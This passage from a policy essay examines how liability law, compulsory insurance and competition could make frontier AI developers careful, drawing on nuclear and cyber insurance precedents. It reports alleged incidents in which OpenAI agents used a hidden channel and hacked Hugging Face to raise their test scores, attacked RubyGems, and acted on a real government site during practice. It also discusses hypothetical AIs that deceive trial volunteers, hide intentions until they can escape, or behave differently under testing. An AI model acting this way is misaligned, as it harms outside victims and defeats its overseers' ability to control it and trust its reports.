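Weil thinks negligence law will still not cover the most important decisions. After a car accident, he points out, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether the driver needed such a big car. He expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have built the model at all. If the standard tests are inadequate, a developer could run them all, release a dangerous model and owe no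 damages for the harm it causes.

Victims also have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its makers understand poorly, though courts may sometimes infer fault from the event itself. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably make that inference without examining the car's data. The same inference seems fairly reasonable when an AI breaks out of a test environment, since the environment is partly meant to contain it.

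It is harder to prove that a developer caused harm when a user or a criminal directly inflicted it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman identified as Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. Police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. Doe says she had already sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen his actions.

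Older industries offer precedents both for and against holding developers liable when others misuse their products. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI. By contrast, a 2005 federal law protects gun makers from liability for crimes that people commit with their products. Some harms are too indirect for a court to hold the original company liable. Weil imagines a company that publishes details of its model, which helps other developers catch up and pushes the leading ones to rush out careless products. Nobody harmed by one of those products could plausibly sue the company that published the details.

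Courts will have to divide fault among several companies. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man's AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system for a full fitness class and gave him another person's place. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the company that set up the agent, the company that trained the underlying model, or the cloud provider that hosted it. Lior thinks that frontier labs are often best positioned to bear most of the responsibility, but that the companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share.

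How courts divide fault between an AI developer and the company that deploys its model will affect how much care each takes. Suppose a safety filter costs $6 million and prevents $10 million of harm on average. If the developer and the deployer each expect to pay half the damages, the filter saves each only $5 million, so neither will buy it alone. Two large companies can agree by contract to share the cost. This is much harder for the developer of an open model, because strangers can download and alter it.

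It remains uncertain whether a model counts as a product. The seller of a defective product can be strictly liable for the harm it does, while the provider of a service is normally liable only for negligence. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI on both grounds, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, they will have to prove that its design was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. Courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care, so the two standards may differ less than they first appear to. Product law also applies only to things that companies sell or distribute, so it may not cover a model that escapes during a company's own tests.

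Members of Congress have proposed to settle some of these points. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would create a kind of negligence rule, making a developer liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her proposal would be the bigger change for the bystanders whom customers' choices do least to protect.

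### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including commercial AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive. A person injured by a faulty AI system could claim even if they had not bought it, but a company whose servers an AI had hacked could not.

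Such a company would usually have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in early 2025. The EU therefore has strict liability for some of the harm AI may cause and leaves the rest to its members' ordinary courts.

### When AI agents hacked other organisations

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that a victim might not use these rules even when the facts are unusually clear. OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind the break-in. It had both built the models and set their task, so it could not blame a customer. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face was not suing. By late September, when someone else went to court, neither company had announced any payment.

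The plaintiff, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), alleges that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack to get data that would improve their test scores. According to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

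A developer that wants to know how well a model can hack has to let it try, so removing the filters was not necessarily careless. The better argument for negligence is that a company that removes one safeguard should make sure the others work. If Hugging Face sued on that basis, it would also face the difficulty that American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which probably make up most of what a hacked company suffers.

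LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. It is not asking for damages. Although the agents did not hack LASST, it claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and faces the same problem of proving intent that concerns lawyers about federal law. It answers that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

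A California law signed in 2025 will help LASST, because it bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. LASST must still prove that OpenAI did something unlawful.

An order of this kind could work where damages would not, because its effect does not depend on the size of the harm or the company's ability to pay. But someone has to notice when the company breaks it, and another attack suggests that people may not.

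In May 2026, an attack using hundreds of malicious software packages forced the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, to suspend new registrations (Kovacs, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, 2026). They did not know who was responsible. Four months later, three outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents very probably were, partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. The packages also used tricks similar to those in an earlier incident that OpenAI had confirmed its agents caused.

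The researchers said OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that either the company still could not find the attack in its own logs or it had found it and kept quiet, and that both possibilities were bad.

For those four months, RubyGems had almost no chance of making OpenAI pay. The case resembles DuPont's pollution more than a plant explosion, because the victims could see the damage but could not trace it. It was much quicker to solve than DuPont's, however, and the agents had left unusually obvious clues. According to the public broadcaster KQED, California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. Heavier damages may do little for victims like RubyGems unless developers have to notify the people their agents harm.

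State governments may be more active than the victims. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. In a separate case, Florida asked a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. In its complaint, the state also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in Florida. Most of DuPont's managers had left or died before the company paid for its pollution, so the threat of personal liability could deter managers in a way that a threat to the company does not.

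### Making small accidents stand in for catastrophes

Even perfect rules for suing over hacked servers would not cover the worst AI disasters. Weil notes that if an AI killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. He proposes making developers of frontier AI strictly liable and adding punitive damages (money beyond what the victims lost) whenever a smaller accident could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe.

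Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a drug trial and struggles to find volunteers honestly. It manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people in ways its makers did not intend, and a more capable system of that kind might do far more harm. Weil wants the court to also charge the company for taking that larger risk.

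The size of the punitive award depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, for an average loss of $100 million a year. If near misses are 100 times as common, the developer has a 1% chance of one each year. Punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would then cost it $100 million a year on average, the same as if it could pay in full for the catastrophe. If near misses are only ten times as common, the award has to be $100 billion, and the developer may not be able to pay that either.

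Weil accepts this limit. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages could deal with harms 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable one. With only ten, they probably could not make developers guard against the most extreme risks. This is a serious problem for the scheme because Weil himself worries about an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to break free of human control, and such an AI would produce few warning shots, perhaps none. The scheme should work better for accidents in which the AI isn't hiding anything, because small accidents of that kind are more likely to happen before large ones.

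Judges would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. In the example above, an expert who thinks one near miss in 100 would become a trillion-dollar catastrophe would recommend an award of $10 billion, while an expert who thinks it is one in 10,000 would recommend $100 million. There is no record of AI catastrophes to show which estimate is right. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods of estimating these risks, but courts could not apply his rule with much confidence until they had those methods.

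American courts also have reason to hesitate because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of actual harm, that guideline would limit the punitive award to less than $100 million, about a hundredth of the $10 billion in the example.

Robin Hanson's "foom liability" avoids some of the guesswork because a court would count warning signs and apply his formula instead of estimating what might have happened. The Hugging Face attack arguably had three of the signs: the agents took other people's property, were poorly supervised, and used a hidden channel, which suggests deception. If Hugging Face lost $10 million (a made-up figure), OpenAI would owe $88 million, the same as the owner in the earlier example. Hugging Face requested a similar amount, $100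 million worth of computing power.

A formula is more predictable than competing expert testimony, but somebody has to choose its numbers. The same $10 million accident with all eight signs would cost the owner about $2.8 billion with a multiplier of two and about $72 billion with a multiplier of three. Hanson's reasoning explains why liability should rise as an accident comes to resemble a disaster, but not how steeply it should rise or why each sign should count equally.

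Both proposals also require an accident that hurts somebody. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, so there was little to compensate. Still, the episode showed a model acting on a real government website when it was supposed to be practising. A regulator could respond to that evidence without waiting for someone to be hurt, but a court could not.

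Delays in reaching a judgment also weaken deterrence. If a company could earn 20% a year by investing in its own growth, a $10 billion award five years from now costs it only about $4 billion in today's money. Courts can add interest, but usually at far lower rates. Within five years a developer will also have replaced the model many times, so any lessons from the lawsuit may come too late for several generations of models.

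Another common objection is that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue. This is true if most of the benefits go to them. But if a model helps find a cure that saves people who never bought anything from the developer, the developer pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit, so it might hold back a model that would benefit the world overall. Weil sees a similar problem with safety research. Every developer can use the results, so each will spend too little on the research even if it expects to pay for its own accidents. He suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage more of it.

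### Whether developers could pay

Under any of these rules, liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a sudden judgment of $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Many smaller companies would probably have gone bankrupt, including Mistral, whose revenue was running at about $30 million a year. Trout was unsure about the two best-known startups, OpenAI (valued at $300 billion) and Anthropic (about $60 billion). Both were losing money and owned little that a court could easily sell, so they could have paid only by raising more money from investors.

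At those valuations, a $20 billion judgment would have equaled about 7% of OpenAI's value and a third of Anthropic's. Both companies have grown very fast since, and in October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A listed company can raise money by issuing new shares, so the leading startups are now more likely to pass the test. But they would have to sell those shares just after a terrible accident, when investors might fear further lawsuits or a government ban.

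A catastrophe could cause a trillion dollars of harm, equivalent to 100,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million a life that American regulators use. The $20 billion of insurance would cover 2% of that. The technology giants' net assets would not cover it either, though their shareholders could in principle lose that much.

In the judgment-proof model, a company takes too little care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion could spend $60 million a year on security to cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident by 0.01 percentage points. The spending would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year. But because the owners can lose only $400 billion, it would save them only $40 million a year, so they won't do it. Even that figure assumes the company would keep its full value until a court took it, but a catastrophe would probably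 lower the value of every AI company at once.

A larger parent company does not necessarily give victims more assets to claim. If Alphabet's AI work caused an accident, victims would want to reach the assets of the whole group. Under rulings like Bestfoods, their ability to do so could depend on which company in the group had trained and run the model.

Trout had expected limited assets to be the main weakness in developers' incentives, but he now thinks competition distorts their choices more. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His argument relies on intuition, and the Texas drillers did behave differently once they had to show they could pay. But AI developers, unlike the drillers, are racing for a prize that their owners think could decide the future of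 humanity. Trout is probably right about the largest developers when an accident causes $20 billion in damage, but if the damage were a trillion dollars, limited assets would weaken their incentives even if they had no rivals.

### Attempts to limit liability

In a September interview, Bessent said AI companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He said the government would not provide one and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

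The requests are more varied than that. Bessent spoke soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. Pringle reports that Amodei used the essay to ask for government support to coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding. Binding standards would not by themselves protect a company from lawsuits by people it harmed, but a company that had met them could more easily argue that it took reasonable care.

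In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout lists three other demands from AI companies: immunity from collusion laws, a regulator for AI alone, and federal preemption of state laws. Preemption, where federal law overrides state law, comes closest to a liability shield because most American negligence and product claims rest on state law, as does the California rule against blaming the AI. A ban on state AI regulations might not affect ordinary lawsuits, but a broadly worded one could remove much of the law Bessent is relying on while Congress is still debating a replacement.

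Anthropic has also lobbied for a bill that would let the government block a model's release only if it risked $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That threshold is high, but it would not cap what victims could recover.

In a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, Anthropic supported holding developers liable for actual catastrophes if their safety plans fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice in a young field may not be safe enough, and that a developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Under the rule Anthropic supported, a developer would owe nothing for a catastrophe that happened despite best practice, so the victims would bear the risk that the whole industry's methods were inadequate.

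In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could reward AI developers who accept outside certification and document their safety work thoroughly. Weil opposes a cap because, although it helps compensate victims quickly, it gives the company no reason to prevent damage above the limit. Inspection can replace the missing incentive if inspectors know how to make the technology safe. Weil thinks they do for nuclear plants but not for frontier AI.

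Limiting only regulatory liability, and only for companies that report critical incidents, may be easier to justify. The task force that threatened developers in October later urged federal agencies to do this, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. The EPA's similar offer to chemical companies in 1991 suggests that this can lead companies to disclose hidden risks. Victims could still be allowed to sue, and the reports could make that easier if victims receive them. The maintainers of RubyGems might then have learned in May who was attacking them. If the reports stay confidential, regulators will know more about the accidents, but victims still won't know whom to sue.

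## Insurance as a private regulator

A court cannot collect more from a company than the company owns, but an insurer can pay victims the rest. Requiring a company to insure may also make it more careful, because its yearly premium reflects the whole risk and may fall if it takes more care.

### How a premium could make a firm careful

In the earlier example, a chemical plant could install a $4 million cooling system that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%. An owner with only $500 million to lose doesn't install the system, because it would reduce the owner's expected losses by only $3 million a year. Now suppose the law requires the owner to insure for the full $1 billion. An insurer that sets premiums just high enough to cover its expected claims charges $10 million a year without the system and $4 million with it. The owner installs the system because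 the $6 million saved on premiums is more than the system costs.

This works only if the cover is large enough, though it doesn't have to match the whole harm. With $100 million of cover, the owner would save $3.6 million ($0.6 million on its premium and $3 million on the risk to its own assets), which is less than the system costs. With $200 million of cover, it would save $4.2 million, so it would install the system.

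The insurer also has to be able to tell how careful its client is. If it can't tell whether the plant has the cooling system, it will charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured owner will save nothing by installing one. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It can leave the public worse off than no insurance would, because an uninsured owner would at least buy an equally good system if it cost $2 million, while the insured owner would not. Insurers therefore inspect their clients, make safety measures a condition of cover and leave clients to pay part of each loss. If the owner had to pay the first $250 million of a loss, the system would save the owner $1.5 million a year even if the insurer didn't know about it.

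An insurer may know that a client is careful and still not lower its premium, perhaps because it sets prices by company size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude prices help, because they rise with the scale of a dangerous activity and discourage firms from doing too much of it. This fits Shavell's model, where the firm with $100 million would have opened the plant for any profit above $1 million but would now have to earn more than its $10 million premium.

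Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, so he has an interest in the subject. He completed the research behind the article before joining, and the company did not fund it. His longer study finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety in rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. They have less to add on product safety, because customers already put some pressure on firms to make safe products. Trout also notes that a government might have to make judgment-proof firms buy cover, as Texas did with its drillers. Insurance does not restrain coercive use, because firms cannot insure themselves against the consequences of their own deliberate attacks.

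Insurance also does little to restrain a firm when victims can't make it pay. An insurer bases its price on the claims it expects, which may be far smaller than the harm. If DuPont had bought cover for C8 in 1984, an insurer that thought the neighbours would never find out about the contamination would have charged very little.

### How reactor owners pay for one another's accidents

American nuclear power has the best-known system of compulsory insurance for disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public, the most that insurers will sell. One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all of it. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its policy in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

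If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, even if their own reactors had no accident. Each pays up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5%. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the first $500 million, at about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that.

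The Act makes it easier for victims to collect compensation. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims avoid much of the argument over fault that a negligence case involves. The money can also arrive quickly. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. Claims and legal costs from that accident came to about $71 million, still the largest total under the Act. No accident has reached the retrospective layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

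The Act does less to make each owner careful with its own reactor. Suppose an owner with one reactor could reduce the yearly chance of an accident that would use up the whole retrospective layer by 1 in 10,000. This would save the industry about $1.5 million a year on average, but the owner would get about $16,000 of that and the owners of the other 94 reactors would get the rest. The pool therefore gives each owner only a weak reason to spend money on its own reactor. Because owners also share the bill for accidents at other reactors, they have a strong reason to worry about those reactors, which helps explain why they inspect one another's plants.

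The owner of a nuclear plant also stands to lose its reactor in a meltdown. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators began to require owners to insure the cleanup of their own sites, and the minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited sells this cover. It is a mutual insurer, so the firms it insures own it and share one another's losses. AI developers have less to lose in this way. OpenAI, for example, still had its models after they broke into Hugging Face.

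Nuclear insurers priced a risk that had almost no history. By the 1970s, Trout reports, they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. This is good evidence that insurers can sometimes cover a new technology before it has caused enough accidents to study.

It is less clear that the price of insurance changed anyone's behaviour. A 20% discount on the average premium would save a site $300,000 a year, which is very little for a nuclear plant. Insurers probably had more influence through their inspections and the conditions they attached to cover. Trout says serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But federal inspectors and the owners were also working to reduce incidents, and the overall decline doesn't show how much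 each contributed. Boomhower's study of Texas drillers is better evidence that compulsory cover can change behaviour.

### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Act are right that the cap is a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents, but the size of the subsidy is very uncertain. Supporters are also right that the Act gives victims a secure source of money that they might not get from an ordinary lawsuit.

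The 2011 Fukushima disaster suggests how much damage the cap might leave uncovered. It involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, uses official Japanese clean-up estimates to put the liabilities at more than 15 times the largest American pool. It also points out that the pool shrinks as reactors close, and that owners would pay their shares over about six years, which makes the payments worth less. The Act limits those payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year.

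To put a yearly value on the cap, economists also have to estimate how often such disasters happen. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) started from the premiums that insurers charged for smaller losses and a government estimate of the chance of the worst loss. They concluded that the $560 million cap in force before 1982 had been worth $60 million a year to each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce it to between $6 million and $15 million a year per reactor.

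By 2008 the cap had risen to about $10 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* valued the resulting subsidy at only $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power from a new plant. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published example of an accident that does $500 billion of damage about three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. Either other accidents account for the difference or one of the numbers is wrong. The office warned against treating its estimate as precise, but added that a subsidy ten times as large would still be only about 1% of the cost.

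Sharing accident costs among reactor owners may weaken deterrence more than capping their liability does. Without the Price-Anderson Act, a utility worth $5 billion that caused a $15 billion accident could lose everything. Under the Act, its private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and it would then owe at most $166 million for each of its reactors. Victims would receive three times what the utility could have paid alone, but the utility would have far less to lose. Raising the cap would do little to change this, because the other owners would pay most of the increase.

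The Union of Concerned Scientists has noted that reactor owners can buy far more cover for damage to their own sites than the industry says is available for damage to other people. If so, the $500 million first layer of liability cover may partly reflect how much owners want to buy, and a government might be able to raise it by requiring more.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. Trout cites a sceptical 2022 article by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, for cases in which insurers did little to reduce harm. Some charged too little to win customers, and others encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurers probably won't price AI risks in ways that lead companies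 to reduce them.

For years, cyber insurers judged a client's security mainly by a long annual questionnaire. The client knew much more about its weaknesses than the insurer did and had an obvious reason to give flattering answers. Technology changed quickly and attackers adapted to each new defence, so last year's losses were a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers sometimes found it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. Trout describes cases in which they provided lawyers to a hacked company, and the lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with it. A written explanation of what went wrong might have helped the company prevent the next attack, but it might also have helped someone prove negligence. DuPont had discouraged paper trails for much the same reason.

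Cyber insurance has become profitable, but this is weak evidence that insurers have solved the problem of moral hazard. An insurer can predict its total claims fairly well from its clients' size and industry, even if it knows little about how careful each one is, so it can make money without making anybody safer.

Trout sees recent progress because insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed to demand certain precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify what clients were doing. Even by Trout's account, the improvements came late, and frontier developers may replace their models many times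 before AI insurers learn as much.

Frontier AI resembles both nuclear power and cybersecurity in some ways. There are only a few leading developers, so an insurer could study each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. But the technology changes at least as fast as cybersecurity, and developers know far more about their models than any outsider. Insurers can test a running AI system by attacking it themselves, which Trout points out is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to its limits. These tests will miss some dangers, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

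### Why insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In January, the company that writes standard policy language for most American commercial insurers published forms that exclude generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

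Lack of data is one reason. Insurers don't know how often AI will cause losses or how large they will be. They also can't easily find out which models a client uses, for what purpose and with what precautions.

One faulty model could also harm thousands of an insurer's clients at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each client has a 1% chance of a total loss every year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 25. If all the clients depend on the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but were much more worried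 about a failure in a widely used model.

Frontier developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million in cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. OpenAI's cover is far below the $20 billion that Trout gave as the commercial limit for one company.

CSIS is mainly concerned that American businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Excluding AI from insurance has a mixed effect on safety. A rich company that loses its AI cover has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to prevent them. If the company is too poor to pay, losing cover leaves its victims uncompensated and does little to make it careful. The company also loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems.

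Some insurers offer specialist AI cover, and a few set conditions. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that the insurer itself evaluated, and underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. These policies usually limit cover to $25 million to $50 million per client. They might improve how a bank uses a chatbot, but they are much too small to influence a developer whose model could cause a disaster.

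CSIS proposes independent organisations to verify companies' precautions and a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the data they lack. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for losses too large for private insurers. A backstop would protect victims and might persuade insurers to return. But a backstop priced too low would create moral hazard of its own, since insurers and developers would both have less to lose from a catastrophe.

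Insurers could also start by estimating the cost of disasters that haven't happened. The federal government has required them to do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout supports the idea because he finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they knowingly cover them. But an insurer that recognises a risk for the first time may exclude it, so the exercise would probably do more good if insurers were also required to provide cover.

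### Insurers or auditors

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, proposes another form of private oversight. It would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors to examine their safety practices and report to federal officials. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors would then have a reason to be lenient in order to keep their clients. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had the same conflict of interest.

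The usual proposal for dealing with lenient auditors is for the government to revoke their licences. Weil argues that officials would need enough expertise to tell when an auditor had been too lenient, and that a government with that expertise would have much less need of private auditors.

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer can hire the same experts as an auditor, but it loses money if they miss something. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he argues that this still works because the people most at risk from a product such as a toaster are usually its buyers. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, so its customers put less pressure on developers to pay for rigorous tests.

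This argument applies well to accidents that an insurer expects to pay for. It is weaker for catastrophes, as Weil accepts, because insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $20 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion accident than from a $20 billion one, so it would charge almost nothing extra for the larger risk. Weil uses the term "insurable layer" for the part of the losses that private insurers can pay.

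For larger harms, he suggests requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. He also suggests that developers could share the cost of one another's catastrophes, as reactor owners do, and that the government could cover some of the losses beyond that. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded more interest from a riskier developer, the interest would work much like an insurance premium.

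Weil also argues that insurers would reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, since tighter security and closer monitoring help prevent both small accidents and large ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because better containment would have prevented it and might also stop something much worse. But an insurer would gain little from precautions that matter only in the worst cases, such as research into whether a future model might hide its intentions for years, because it could not pay for the resulting damage anyway.

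### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout would require the leading developers to insure only against catastrophes. A broader mandate would cover many routine accidents that markets and liability already discourage, and insurers might spend most of their effort on those. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives. A captive would be a poor check on its parent and would have no reason to help the rest of the industry become safer.

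He would prefer one specialised insurer for all the developers, ideally a mutual that they owned. One advantage is that such an insurer would have more reason than any single developer to pay for safety research, since it would save money whenever any member became safer. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers offer the cover through a joint company, probably at a higher price.

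Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue for a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review its members' accidents and pool their safety research. All three work for AIUC, which has raised $40 million to develop insurance-backed standards for AI agents, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*. The company could gain a great deal from wider use of AI insurance, so their confidence in the proposal counts for less than a disinterested party's would, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

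A small mutual would give its members stronger incentives than the nuclear pool does. Suppose five developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion toward any member's accident. A developer that caused $100 billion of damage would pay a fifth of it, compared with about one ninety-fifth for the owner of a single reactor. Each member could also lose $20 billion if a rival was careless, so it would want to know what its rivals were doing. The mutual could strengthen these incentives by charging careless members more.

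Weil expects competition between insurers to keep premiums accurate, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. This is probably right for common accidents. But for a disaster that might happen once in 50 years, an insurer could charge too little for decades and keep the profits, and a careless developer would look for that insurer. Under Trout's proposal, a developer could not shop around because only one mutual insurer would be available.

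The mutual would have its own conflict of interest, however, because the companies it inspected would also own it. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. That should stop one developer from getting special treatment, but it would not help if all of them wanted looser standards, for example to release their next models sooner. Reactor owners answer to federal inspectors as well as their insurers, and a mutual for AI developers would need a similar outside check.

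Even $100 billion would cover only a tenth of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. AI developers that insured one another might also be unable to pay what they had promised, because an accident that serious could wipe out much of the value of every AI company at once. Reactor owners would have a similar problem if a meltdown led the government to close other plants, but most could still sell electricity from the reactors that stayed open. AI developers would be safer insurers of one another if they had to set money aside in advance, but this would leave them less to spend on computing power.

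## Competition: when it rewards safety and when it punishes it

A developer that sets money aside for accidents or spends longer on testing has less to spend on its next model. It may lose customers to a rival that does neither, or win customers who want a safer product. Economists have arguments for both outcomes, and older industries provide examples of each.

### Who pays for a precaution

Suppose a $40 part would prevent an average of $100 of harm to the person who buys a machine. A maker that leaves the part out saves $40, but a buyer who knows about the danger will want a discount of $100, so the maker loses either money or sales. The optimistic claim about competition is that when customers can see a danger to themselves and can switch suppliers, firms have to take every precaution that those customers value at more than it costs.

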